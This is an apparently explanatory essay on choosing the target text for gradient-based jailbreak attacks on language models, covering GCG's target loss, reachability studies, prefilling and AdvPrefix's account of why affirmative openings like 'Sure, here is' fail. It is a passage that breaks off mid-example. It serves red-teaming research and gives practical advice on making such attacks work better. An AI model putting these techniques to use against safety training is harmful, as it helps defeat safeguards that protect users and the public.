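# Rewording the target of an adversarial attack on a language model: ease of attack against fidelity to the intended meaning

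## What an attack target is, and what rewording it changes

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A chatbot writes its answers by picking one piece after another. Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests. An adversarial attack is an input constructed to get around that training, or more broadly to make the model produce an output its developers did not intend. Such inputs are useful to criminals and to people who test models for weaknesses. Much of the work of finding them is done by search programs that try many inputs and keep the ones that score best, so someone has to specify what to score.

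An attacker usually chooses a piece of text, the *target*, and runs a program to find an input that makes the model produce it. The attacker wants some content, the *intended meaning*, and the target is only one wording of it. Models give different wordings of the same content very different probabilities, so an attacker who is stuck can sometimes reword the target instead of searching harder. However, the easier wording may no longer mean the same thing. *Fidelity* is the degree to which the new target, or the answer the attack finally gets, keeps the intended meaning. Even for a six-word sentence about a library, the easiest wording to produce may not be the one that best keeps the meaning.

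### Target loss

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on everything that came before. The probability of a longer text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For an input *x* and a target *y* of *H* tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

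Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the negative logarithm of this product as the quantity their attack tries to lower. It is the *target loss*:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A lower loss means the target is easier to elicit. A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to produce the target, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 to the loss.

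In an invented example, a model gives the six words of "The library is closed on Monday" the probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.25, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, in order. Their product is 0.001. The words' losses are 0.22, 0.69, 1.39, 3.00, 0.92 and 0.69, for a total of 6.91. The word "closed" accounts for more than two fifths of that total. A wording that avoids this word could have a far lower total loss and still mean exactly the same thing to a reader.

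Length also affects the loss, because each extra token multiplies the target's probability by a number no greater than one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the expected probability of a text shrinks exponentially with its length, and that some researchers therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. The loss above is not divided this way, so cutting words off the end of a target never raises it and nearly always lowers it, but may also remove part of the content.

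### How a search lowers the loss

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix of extra tokens, which begins as meaningless filler. Ideally, the program would try every possible single-token replacement in the suffix and keep the one that lowers the target loss most, but that would take far too many runs of the model.

GCG therefore uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly, for each position in the suffix and each token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that token were placed there. The estimate is rough because it treats swapping one token for another as a small, smooth change. So the program uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of replacements, then runs the model on a random sample of them to compute the exact loss for each. It makes the replacement with the lowest loss and repeats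 the process from the new suffix. The target affects this procedure only through the loss, and the program never checks what the target means or whether the suffix makes sense.

Several later attacks improved the search but kept the same loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), for instance, replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, and keeps the GCG loss. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran 14 search methods on four open models with the same computing limit and the same kind of target. Two GCG variants ranked best, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5, so the 2023 method is no longer the best available but is still close to it.

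### Why GCG fixes only the opening

Zou and colleagues decided against using one complete answer as the target, mainly because a request usually has many acceptable answers. The model under attack may be more likely to give some of these than the one the attacker wrote, but a search for that one answer gets no credit for the others. Such an objective is *overconstrained*, meaning that it requires needlessly specific wording, which makes it hard to optimise. Zou and colleagues also wanted a single suffix that would work on many different requests, and a full answer fits only one.

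They chose an *opening target*, which fixes the first words of the answer and leaves the rest to the model. The opening agrees to help and repeats the request. For the request "Tell me when the library opens", it would be something like "Sure, here is when the library opens:". They expected that a model that had begun to comply would most likely continue. The target loss covers only the opening, so it doesn't measure whether the model does continue.

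The target could be even shorter, such as the single word "Sure". Earlier attacks on models that take images as well as text often succeeded with a one-token target. Zou and colleagues saw that in a text attack, the suffix could meet this target by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. "Sure" would become a very likely first word and the loss would fall, but the model wouldn't answer the request. Such an objective is *misspecified*, meaning that an input can satisfy it without producing what the attacker intended. To guard against this, Zou and colleagues had the opening repeat the request.

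Their own results give some idea of how much the choice matters. In one test, the model had to produce an exact string, averaging 16 tokens. In another, any reasonable attempt to comply with an instruction counted. Both tests measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a stated *judge* counts as successful. The judge was an exact match for the strings and, where necessary, a person's opinion for the instructions. AutoPrompt, an older search method, succeeded on 25% of the strings and 95% of the instructions with Vicuna-7B, and on 3% and 45% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG succeeded on 88% and 99% with Vicuna, but 57% and 56% with Llama-2.

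The looser goal made an enormous difference to the weaker search and, on one of the two models, none to the stronger. This is suggestive at best, because the strings and the instructions asked for different things, and the search controlled the whole prompt in the exact-string test but only a suffix in the other. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the search method fixed and changing one ingredient of the attack at a time. Replacing the loss formula, or adding terms to it, brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard affirmative target with a response from a jailbroken version of the same model (one that no longer refuses) raised the median success on unseen requests by more than half. They conclude that the standard target is a bottleneck. They tested only one model, Gemma-3-12B, and built the attacks from 15 requests, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The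 direction agrees with Zou and colleagues' worry about full answers, that the wording an attacker wants need not be one the model readily produces. *AdvPrefix* (2024) turns this into a selection rule, preferring openings with a low loss at the start of the search.

### Rewording the answer and rewording the request

An attacker can reword either the request or the target, and the literature uses much the same vocabulary for both. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rewords the request. It takes a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly and rephrases it until the model picks a wrong option. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The target, a single wrong letter such as "B", stays the same. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a wrong answer with a false explanation at least once in 30 tries on about 10% of the original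 questions and about 37% of the reworded ones.

Side by side, the two problems look like this, where ≡ stands for "means the same as":

- Rewording the request: keep the target *y* and look for an input *x′* ≡ *x* that makes *L(x′, y)* small.
- Rewording the target: keep the intended meaning and look for a text *y′* ≡ *y* that makes *L(x, y′)* small, usually before a search such as GCG goes to work on the input.

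Rewording must preserve meaning for a different reason in each case. If a reworded question has drifted to "24 = 3p", the model's new answer may be correct, and the tester has found no fault in the model. If a reworded target has drifted, the attack can meet its measure of success by producing something nobody wanted. From here on, the concern is rewording the target. One attack can reword both the question and the target, and a gain in success is then hard to interpret until the experimenter separates the two effects.

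### When two texts mean the same

*Semantic equivalence* is sameness of meaning between two texts. Under the common working definition, two texts are equivalent if each entails the other. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) adopts a version of entailment in which one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. A reworded target that follows from the intended meaning but does not entail it has lost part of that meaning. For example, "The library is closed on Monday" entails "The library is closed on at least one day", but not the reverse.

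The definition is imprecise. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis allow paraphrases to convey "almost" the same information, as when "constructed" a bridge becomes "is the constructor of" a bridge, which may be unfinished. Meaning also depends on context. Kuhn and colleagues note that the word "Paris" alone does not entail that Paris is the capital of France, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

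Researchers use four tests for equivalence. The first is mutual entailment, in which a classifier trained to recognise inferences checks whether each text follows from the other. The second is embedding similarity, in which an encoder turns each text into a vector and the score is how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The third is a judge model, another language model instructed to compare the two texts and return a verdict. The judge in SECA must confirm, among other things, that the new text adds nothing and leaves out nothing essential. The fourth is human judgement, which often serves as the standard for the automatic tests, as in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The automatic tests make mistakes, and a later section covers how often. For example, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification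 Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured an average embedding similarity of 0.91 between answers that contradict each other.

### The library example

Suppose a user asks about the library's hours on Monday, and a tester wants the model to convey that the library is closed that day. The tester has four candidate targets. The probabilities are invented, and the first row is the six-word sentence from above.

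| Candidate target | Probability | Target loss | Intended meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is closed on Monday | 0.001 | 6.91 | yes |
| The library isn't open on Monday | 0.008 | 4.83 | yes |
| On Monday the library is closed | 0.004 | 5.52 | yes |
| The library has shorter hours on Monday | 0.20 | 1.61 | no |

Switching from the first wording to the second makes the target eight times as likely and lowers the loss by 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. The second wording gives the reader everything the first did, so the gain is legitimate, and the change takes the tester only a moment's thought.

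The tester could also accept any of the three equivalent wordings. An answer can begin with only one of them, so their probabilities add up to 0.013, which gives the group a loss of 4.34. (The losses themselves do not add.) The group is 13 times as likely as the first wording but only about 1.6 times as likely as the best one, so in this example most of the benefit comes from picking the most likely wording. With many wordings of nearly equal probability, most of the benefit would come from accepting any of them.

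A tester who chooses by loss alone will pick the fourth sentence, which is 25 times as likely as the best equivalent wording and about 15 times as likely as all three combined. But a reader who believed that sentence would go to the library on Monday and find it closed. An attack on this target could reach a success rate of 100% by exact match without the model ever conveying that the library is closed. The tester has to check meaning first and compare losses only among the sentences that pass, which leads to the second row. The check needs care, because the fourth sentence shares its topic and most of its words with the first, and embedding similarity handles such pairs badly.

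The sum over wordings is the same calculation that Kuhn and colleagues use to define the probability of a meaning. If *c* is the set of all texts that share a meaning, then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

In their illustration, a model answers the question about France's capital with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1, so the meaning "Paris" has a probability of 0.9. In practice, nobody can list every member of *c*. The combined probability of the three library sentences is only a lower bound on the probability that the model's answer means "closed", because the four candidates in the table leave 0.787 for all other answers, some of which may also mean "closed".

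Real models show the same pattern. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. The model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead. The right answer in a rare wording lost to a wrong answer in a common one, just as "closed" loses to "shorter hours". They explain that all the ways of naming one thing compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a test that lists only one of them misses the probability on the rest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds that this competition cannot change which of the two leading options wins if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between them.

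*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that theory gives no special reason to expect even true paraphrases to get similar probabilities, partly because paraphrases seldom mean exactly the same thing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares the original wording of each option in multiple-choice tests with its best-scoring paraphrase. The paraphrase raised the log-likelihood of wrong options about as much as that of correct ones. In one English test, the average gain was 1.50 for correct options and 1.79 for wrong ones; in a Spanish test, the figures were 1.83 and 1.71. If the logarithms are natural, these gains are factors of roughly four and a half to six, the same order as the invented eightfold gain above.

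## Which strings a model can be made to produce

The paraphrase figures above describe how likely a wording is before anyone attacks the model. An attacker also needs to know whether a search will find an input that produces the wording, and how long that input must be. Some attackers, as in *AdvPrefix*, choose targets on the plausible assumption that a wording with a low initial loss is easier to force. Requests that a model refuses are a poor test of this assumption because refusal training also affects the result. Five studies come closer to testing it by making models produce more or less arbitrary text, such as single tokens, strings of digits, first sentences of Wikipedia articles and passages from books. Most of this text is harmless, although one study uses openings of harmful answers and another includes some harmful sentences.

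### Reachable texts

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow the term *reachable* from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with which states an operator can steer a system into. They call a text reachable if some input within a stated length limit makes the model produce it. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each input has exactly one output. They also exclude the trivial case in which the user writes the target into the model's answer.

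A low enough target loss guarantees that a text is reachable, but it isn't necessary. If some input gives a text a probability above one half, which means a target loss below 0.69, then each of its tokens also has a probability above one half at its own step. No other token can be more likely, so greedy decoding will produce the text. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) state the equivalent result that if no input elicits a text under greedy decoding, no input can give it a probability above one half under random sampling. A text can be reachable with a much higher loss, as long as each token is at least slightly more likely than any alternative.

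A string is reachable if some input makes the model produce it. A failed search doesn't rule this out, because a better search might have found such an input. The success rates below are therefore lower bounds on the share of strings that are reachable.

### Single tokens

The simplest target is one token. Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model continue it with the target. They began with a one-token prompt and lengthened it only when the search failed. For prompts of fewer than four tokens, they worked backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. For longer prompts, they used GCG.

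| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikipedia | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The middle row averages about 87%. Over the range tested, each extra prompt token cut the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. With four or fewer prompt tokens, some of the tokens in the vocabulary that the model was least likely to write next became the most likely.

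Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can do, for one component of the model. In a self-attention layer, which is where a language model mixes information from different tokens, the output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens it takes in. Some of these come from the fixed passage and some from the attacker's prompt. If the passage's contribution points too far away from the output the attacker wants, the prompt has to cancel the difference, and *k* prompt tokens of limited size can cancel only so much. In their notation, an output is unreachable if

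$$\lVert Y_{\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

where $Y_{\perp}$ is the part of the passage's contribution that points away from the wanted output, and *γ* depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the maximum size of a prompt token. The limit grows linearly with *k*, which fits the finding that longer prompts reach more targets. But a real model stacks many such layers with other operations in between, so the theorem can't tell a tester which words are out of reach. It also offers no explanation for the 54% of random tokens that the search missed. Some of those may simply have needed more than the few dozen GCG steps that each attempt got.

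### Longer targets

A number is a good test of how long a target string can be, because it has hardly any alternative wordings and a chatbot is unlikely to produce it unprompted. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) added 256 optimised tokens to the input of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and the model answered with a 15-digit number of their choosing every time. The 70B version, which is ten times larger, behaved similarly.

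Geiping and colleagues then varied the lengths of both the number and the attack, and found that longer numbers needed longer attacks. They had expected the two lengths to grow roughly in proportion. The results broadly fit that, but the attack may have to grow faster than the target, in which case the model's context window would limit how much text an attacker could force it to produce. The results are too noisy to tell, because GCG makes random choices, and a better search might find shorter attacks that work. The success score is also ambiguous because it averages how much of the target appeared in each of 50 sampled answers per attack. A score of 50% could mean that the model produced the whole number half the time or half the number every time.

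In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024; James Zou, not the Zou of GCG) used a stricter measure and more ordinary targets. They took 200 targets from each of four sources: first sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful sentences published with GCG. They attacked the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna. The user's whole message was 20 optimised tokens that look like gibberish, and an attack succeeded if the model's greedy answer contained the target word for word.

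For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on LLaMA-2-7B. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on LLaMA-2-7B from 40% to 67% for the Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for the headlines. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, since every later token also depends on what the model has already written.

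Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful inputs fail, so a model that can be made to produce a text may do so only for one exact input.

### Soft prompts, and how many strings there are to reach

Meyer and colleagues measured the relation between input length and output length much more cleanly, but with inputs that nobody can type. A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A *soft prompt* supplies the vectors directly. These vectors can take any values, including ones that match no token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter can adjust them smoothly, which is much easier than swapping whole tokens.

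The experiments covered models of 160 million to 3 billion parameters from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each experiment optimised a soft prompt of one to five vectors while the model stayed frozen, then checked whether greedy decoding reproduced a target exactly. The targets were book passages and strings of random tokens, 20 for each combination of prompt length and target length.

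For a given number of soft-prompt vectors, success stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the length at which half the targets succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors (R² of 0.999 for book passages and 0.995 for random strings), though each fit rests on only five prompt lengths. The same number of vectors could produce longer book passages than random strings. These results don't support Geiping and colleagues' suspicion that attacks must grow faster than their targets, but they don't refute it either. The extra growth they saw could come from the difficulty of searching over typed tokens, which a soft prompt avoids.

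Eliciting a text with a soft prompt does not show that any typed prompt would work, because each vector in a soft prompt can carry far more information than a token. An attacker also needs access to the model's internals to supply a soft prompt. However, a proof that no soft prompt of a given length can elicit a text also rules out typed prompts of that length, because every typed prompt is a possible soft prompt.

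The limit that Meyer and colleagues prove comes from counting. A model computes with finite precision, so it can't tell two very similar soft prompts apart. If *m* is the number of vectors, *d* the number of entries in each, *r* the largest size the vectors can have and *ε* the smallest difference the model registers, then the model can distinguish at most (1 + 2*r*/*ε*)<sup>*dm*</sup> soft prompts. Under greedy decoding each of them leads to one output. A vocabulary of |*V*| tokens allows |*V*|<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* tokens, and so

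$$\text{share of } n\text{-token strings that are reachable} \le \frac{(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}}{|V|^{n}}$$

Once *n* passes a threshold proportional to *m*, the bound drops below 1 and then shrinks by a factor of |*V*| with every further token. This matches the sharp collapse in the experiments. The basic version of the bound allows strings about 8 to 20 times as long as the book passages the models could actually reproduce. With a more realistic account of which vectors occur in practice, the factor falls to between about 5 and 11. (The abstract puts it below 10, but two of the seven models come out slightly above.)

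For typed text, the same argument is simpler and gives a much tighter bound. There are |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> prompts of *m* tokens, so at most a fraction |*V*|<sup>*m*−*n*</sup> of all *n*-token strings is reachable. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 20-token prompts can produce at most one in 32,000 of all 21-token strings, however good the search is. But almost all of those strings are gibberish, and the sentences anyone would choose as a target are such a small fraction of the total that the bound doesn't rule out reaching every one of them.

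Meyer and colleagues prove, under a stronger assumption about precision, that the number of reachable strings is finite even with no limit on prompt length. As a partial check, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof, which makes its own assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model gives some probability. Both results can be true because a behaviour covers many possible strings.

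### Low-perplexity targets

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, adjusted for length. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Cherepanova and Zou expected texts with a low perplexity to be easier targets. These were their success rates by source:

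| Model | AdvBench | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Text from AdvBench and Wikipedia was the easiest to force from every model, and it also had the lowest average perplexity. But the four sources give only four data points per model, and emails differ from encyclopaedia articles in many ways besides perplexity. When Cherepanova and Zou compared individual targets instead of whole sources, they found no clear trend. The harmful sentences were easier to force than the harmless ones, even though developers train chat models to avoid harmful text, so refusal training evidently did little against such inputs.

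They also tried to force strings of random tokens, which have a very high perplexity, and succeeded less than 3% of the time. They take this as further support for their hypothesis, but it is weaker than it looks. The strings varied in length and the prompts had 20 tokens, so by the count above, any random string of more than 20 tokens could almost certainly not be produced. Only the shorter strings are informative, and the overall success rate combines them with the longer ones.

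A better test kept the targets fixed and changed the model. Other researchers had fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou wrote 60 targets about the books, and GCG succeeded on 66% of them with the original model and 36% with the fine-tuned one. The average perplexity of the targets rose from 3.19 to 4.28. (These figures may be logarithms, since the paper elsewhere reports perplexities below 1, which are impossible.) Differences in the targets' length or wording therefore can't explain the drop in success. But the fine-tuning may have changed more than the targets' likelihood, for instance by teaching the model to write other things in the same situations.

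The soft-prompt experiments support this. Soft prompts could make a model produce longer strings when the text came from a book than when it was random. Meyer and colleagues think this is because natural text is partly predictable, so the prompt has to supply less information.

Word-for-word matching guarantees fidelity, but it counts harmless variations as failures. Cherepanova and Zou tried a looser rule, which accepted any answer whose embedding similarity to the target was above 0.9. On the Wikipedia targets, this raised success from 66% to 80% for Vicuna-7B and from 40% to 51% for LLaMA-2-7B. Their published examples show both the appeal and the risk of a looser rule. For the target "Let me know if you have questions", the model wrote "Let me know if you have any questions" and carried on, which any reader would accept. The paper lists this as a success, although it isn't an exact match.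 For a target about an album by the pop group Glukoza, the model kept the album title and most of the sentence but attributed the album to a different band, which made the statement false.

### Does the initial loss predict anything?

The evidence so far suggests that likely texts are easier to force. However, Bhargava and colleagues plotted the loss of each target token before the attack against the length of the shortest prompt that worked, and found the initial loss a "poor predictor" of that length. Among the random tokens they managed to reach, the required length was nearly unrelated to how highly the model had ranked the token beforehand.

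Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. Cherepanova and Zou fixed the prompt length and recorded whether the attack worked, while Bhargava and colleagues recorded how long the prompt had to be for the attack to work. Bhargava and colleagues' data also show a large effect of likelihood on whether the target was reached. On Falcon-7B, the success rate was 89% for the model's 75 likeliest tokens and 46% for tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of about 65,000. For individual targets, Cherepanova and Zou predicted ease no better than Bhargava and colleagues did. Both sets of results fit the view that initial likelihood separates very different groups of targets but ranks targets within a group poorly.

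The plots also show that a low initial loss is a fairly reliable sign that a token is easy, which the phrase "poor predictor" obscures. Targets with a low initial loss never needed long prompts. A high loss is of little use for prediction, because those targets sometimes needed long prompts and sometimes short ones. The true relation may also be stronger than the plots suggest, because a required length can be measured only for targets that the search reached. It failed to reach more than half of the random tokens. If those were mostly the ones with the highest loss, leaving them out would hide part of the pattern.

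Whether the target is a single token or a sentence probably matters too. The logarithm of the perplexity is the average loss per token, while the target loss is the total, so the two are the same for a single token but not for a sentence. A 10-token target with an average loss of 3 per token has a total loss of 30, and a 25-token target with an average of 2 has a total of 50. The longer target should therefore be easier judging by perplexity but harder judging by total loss. Length strongly affected success in *Talking Nonsense*, so total loss might well have predicted the results for single sentences better than perplexity did, but Cherepanova and Zou don't report that comparison.

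Initial loss may matter more for sentences than for single tokens because fewer short prompts can produce a whole sentence. Ten prompt tokens allow far more combinations than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so at least one combination is likely to work for any given token. Which one works, and how short it is, may depend on accidental associations that the model learned in training. A long sentence is harder to produce because one short prompt has to get every token right in sequence. The amount of information in the target, which its total loss measures, could then become the main constraint. This explanation is speculative, but it would account for both findings.

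Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, although no model appears in both studies. Bhargava and colleagues saw the same weak relation in all three of their models, and in the other study, much the same sources were easy for all four chat models.

Much of a target's apparent difficulty must depend on the search method. When Cherepanova and Zou replaced GCG with the older AutoPrompt, success on the same Wikipedia targets fell from 40% to 15% on LLaMA-2-7B. GCG also misses good inputs. On Vicuna-7B, a plain request to repeat the sentence gave the Wikipedia targets an average loss of 0.09 per token, compared with 0.26 for the optimised gibberish. (That request contains the target, so it is often longer than the 20 tokens that GCG could use.) On LLaMA-2-7B the gibberish did better, with 0.60 against 1.90. If the search often misses a shorter prompt, then the "required" length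 in Bhargava and colleagues' plots partly reflects chance in the search, and no property of the target could predict it well.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, provide the most recent evidence on typed text, using a deliberately crude search without gradients. The search changes one token at a time, trying five random replacements and keeping the best one if it lowers the target loss. The user's message consists of 100 tokens chosen by the search and contains no request. The 50 targets are openings of harmful answers, so these results, unlike most of the others, involve refusal. A judge model scored the answers the model gave during the search, and an attack counted as a success if the best answer got full marks for both harmfulness and coherence with the target.

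| Model | Success rate | Average number of evaluations (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 18,000 (28,000) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64% | 38,000 (33,000) |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 34,000 (34,000) |
| Gemma-7B | 52% | 49,000 (35,000) |

Counting the best answer from a search of up to 100,000 evaluations favors the attack. Even so, it is notable that such a simple method works at all without a request in the input. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, and Rando and Vaiter conclude that difficulty depends heavily on the target. Some of the spread must be luck, because the search is random, and only repeated runs on the same target would show how much. Rando and Vaiter computed each target's initial loss to express progress as a fraction of it, but their main results don't include a test of whether that loss predicts the number of evaluations. Adding one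 would be useful and take little extra work.

### Choosing among wordings

None of the five studies compares different wordings of the same content, which is the choice a tester faces. The large differences in ease were between very different groups, such as the 75 most likely tokens and the whole vocabulary, or sentences and gibberish. Paraphrases usually differ much less. In the multiple-choice comparison described earlier, switching to the best-scoring paraphrase improved the log-likelihood by less than 2 on average. I don't expect the initial loss to rank such close alternatives reliably, because it helped little with individual targets here.

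The initial loss is still worth computing as a coarse filter. A wording with a low loss is probably easy to force, and a tester who has two equally faithful wordings loses nothing by starting with the likelier one. But a high loss alone is not a good reason to discard a wording. In the library example, "The library isn't open on Monday" has a loss of 4.83 and "On Monday the library is closed" has a loss of 5.52. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a gap of that size determines which one a search will reach first, so it makes sense to try both. A tester should also try them before settling for "The library has shorter hours on Monday", which has a loss of 1.61 but changes the meaning, because the faithful wordings may need only a few more prompt tokens.

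The case for shorter targets is stronger. Success fell steeply with target length in Cherepanova and Zou's experiments, and Geiping and colleagues found that longer numbers needed longer attacks. A tester can often shorten a target without losing content, for instance by writing "isn't" for "is not" where that takes fewer tokens. Dropping "on Monday" would save more tokens, but the sentence would no longer answer the user's question.

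Unlike these experiments, most real attacks, such as GCG, normally keep the user's request in the input alongside the optimised tokens, and the request makes some answers much more likely than others. Rando and Vaiter note that an earlier random search, which kept the request and added a carefully written template, succeeded on all the same targets with far fewer evaluations. A loss measured after the actual request might therefore be a better guide than one measured in an unrelated context. Testing this would require a set of requests, several equally faithful wordings of each answer at about the same length, and repeated runs of the same search on every wording.

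## AdvPrefix: choosing an opening that suits the model

Sicheng Zhu and four colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland came closer to making the comparison that those five studies leave out. In *AdvPrefix*, first posted in December 2024, they kept the requests and the search method fixed and changed the opening that the search tried to force. Researchers had worked far more on search methods than on targets, and this was the first detailed analysis of the choice of target.

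AdvPrefix reports attacks on four small open models: Llama-2-7B-Chat (released in July 2023), Llama-3-8B-Instruct (April 2024), Gemma-2-9B (June 2024) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (July 2024). All four are two to three years old, so the percentages below describe a past generation of models. The analysis of what makes a good target is much less dated.

### Two faults in the standard opening

Zhu and colleagues argue that the target Zou and colleagues used is still overconstrained and misspecified, even though its opening was chosen to avoid both problems.

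The target "Sure, here is" is overconstrained because it imposes one phrase on every model. Llama-3 rarely begins an answer with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". When the target was shortened to "Here is", GCG consistently reached a lower final loss on Llama-3. Making the target easier evidently wasn't enough to ensure a clear rise in attack success. AdvPrefix reports in its main text that success rose, but in the caption to the plotted runs that it stayed the same or improved slightly.

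The evidence that the opening is misspecified is stronger. AdvPrefix sorts failed attacks into three kinds, illustrated here with the library example. In a *direct refusal*, the model never produces the opening. An *incomplete* answer begins "Sure, here is when the library opens:" and then stops or says that the model cannot help. An *unfaithful* answer discusses something else at length, such as the opening hours of a library in a video game. In one real example from the paper, the model read the verb "plant" in a dangerous request in its gardening sense and recommended regular watering.

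With the standard opening and a 20-token suffix, GCG failed on 83% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, but the kinds of failure differed widely. Llama-2 refused directly in 72% of attempts. Gemma-2 refused in only 4%, but gave an unfaithful answer in 68% and an incomplete one in 17%. The search therefore almost always avoided a refusal from Gemma-2, but the attacker still rarely got a useful answer.

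Attacks that reached a lower loss didn't succeed more often, which indicates that the target was poorly specified. As the final loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers took their place, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Earlier researchers had also noticed that a low loss doesn't guarantee success, and had blamed the first token. If the model starts with "I" instead of "Sure", it never produces the rest of the opening, however likely the later words are. Zhu and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which the model produces the whole opening but the answer is still useless.

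To rule out a weak search as the cause, AdvPrefix replaced the search with *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it and letting it continue. This is equivalent to reaching a target loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but success was not much higher than under GCG. The models continued the standard opening with incomplete or unfaithful answers, which a better search could not have prevented.

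### The ideal objective and a workable substitute

Let *A* be the set of all answers that a judge would accept as complete and faithful. The attacker would ideally look for an input *x* that minimises

$$L_{\text{ideal}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x)$$

This extends the sum of the three "closed" sentences' probabilities to every acceptable answer. Nobody can compute the full sum, because *A* contains too many texts.

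An opening target is also a sum over a set of answers, though a different set. The probability that an answer begins with the opening *o* is the total probability of all the answers that begin that way:

$$p(o \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ begins with } o} p(y \mid x)$$

This set can differ from *A* in two ways, which are the two faults. A search for the opening "Sure, here is when the library opens:" gives no credit to "The library opens at nine", which is an acceptable answer. If the model prefers answers like this, the target is overconstrained. The search gives full credit to "Sure, here is when the library opens: I'm afraid I can't share that", which isn't acceptable. If the model prefers answers like this, the target is misspecified. One opening can easily have both faults, and fixing one may not help with the other.

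Zhu and colleagues considered giving up openings altogether. An attacker could sample many complete answers at every step of the search and have a judge score them, but that is expensive. Predicting the rest of the answer from the model's internal state would be cheaper, but current techniques see only a few tokens ahead, while telling a faithful answer from an unfaithful one often takes hundreds of tokens. An opening needs no sampling. They therefore kept openings and looked for better ones, allowing the search to aim at several at once:

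$$L(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(o_i \mid x)$$

No opening on the list can be the beginning of another, because some answers would then be counted twice. For example, every answer that begins "The library opens at nine" also begins "The library opens".

### Why the log of a sum is not a sum of logs

Computing the loss of each opening separately and adding the losses gives a different objective, which is a bad one for this purpose. Suppose there are two acceptable openings, "The library opens at" and "Opening time is", and a search has found two inputs, P and Q. The numbers are invented.

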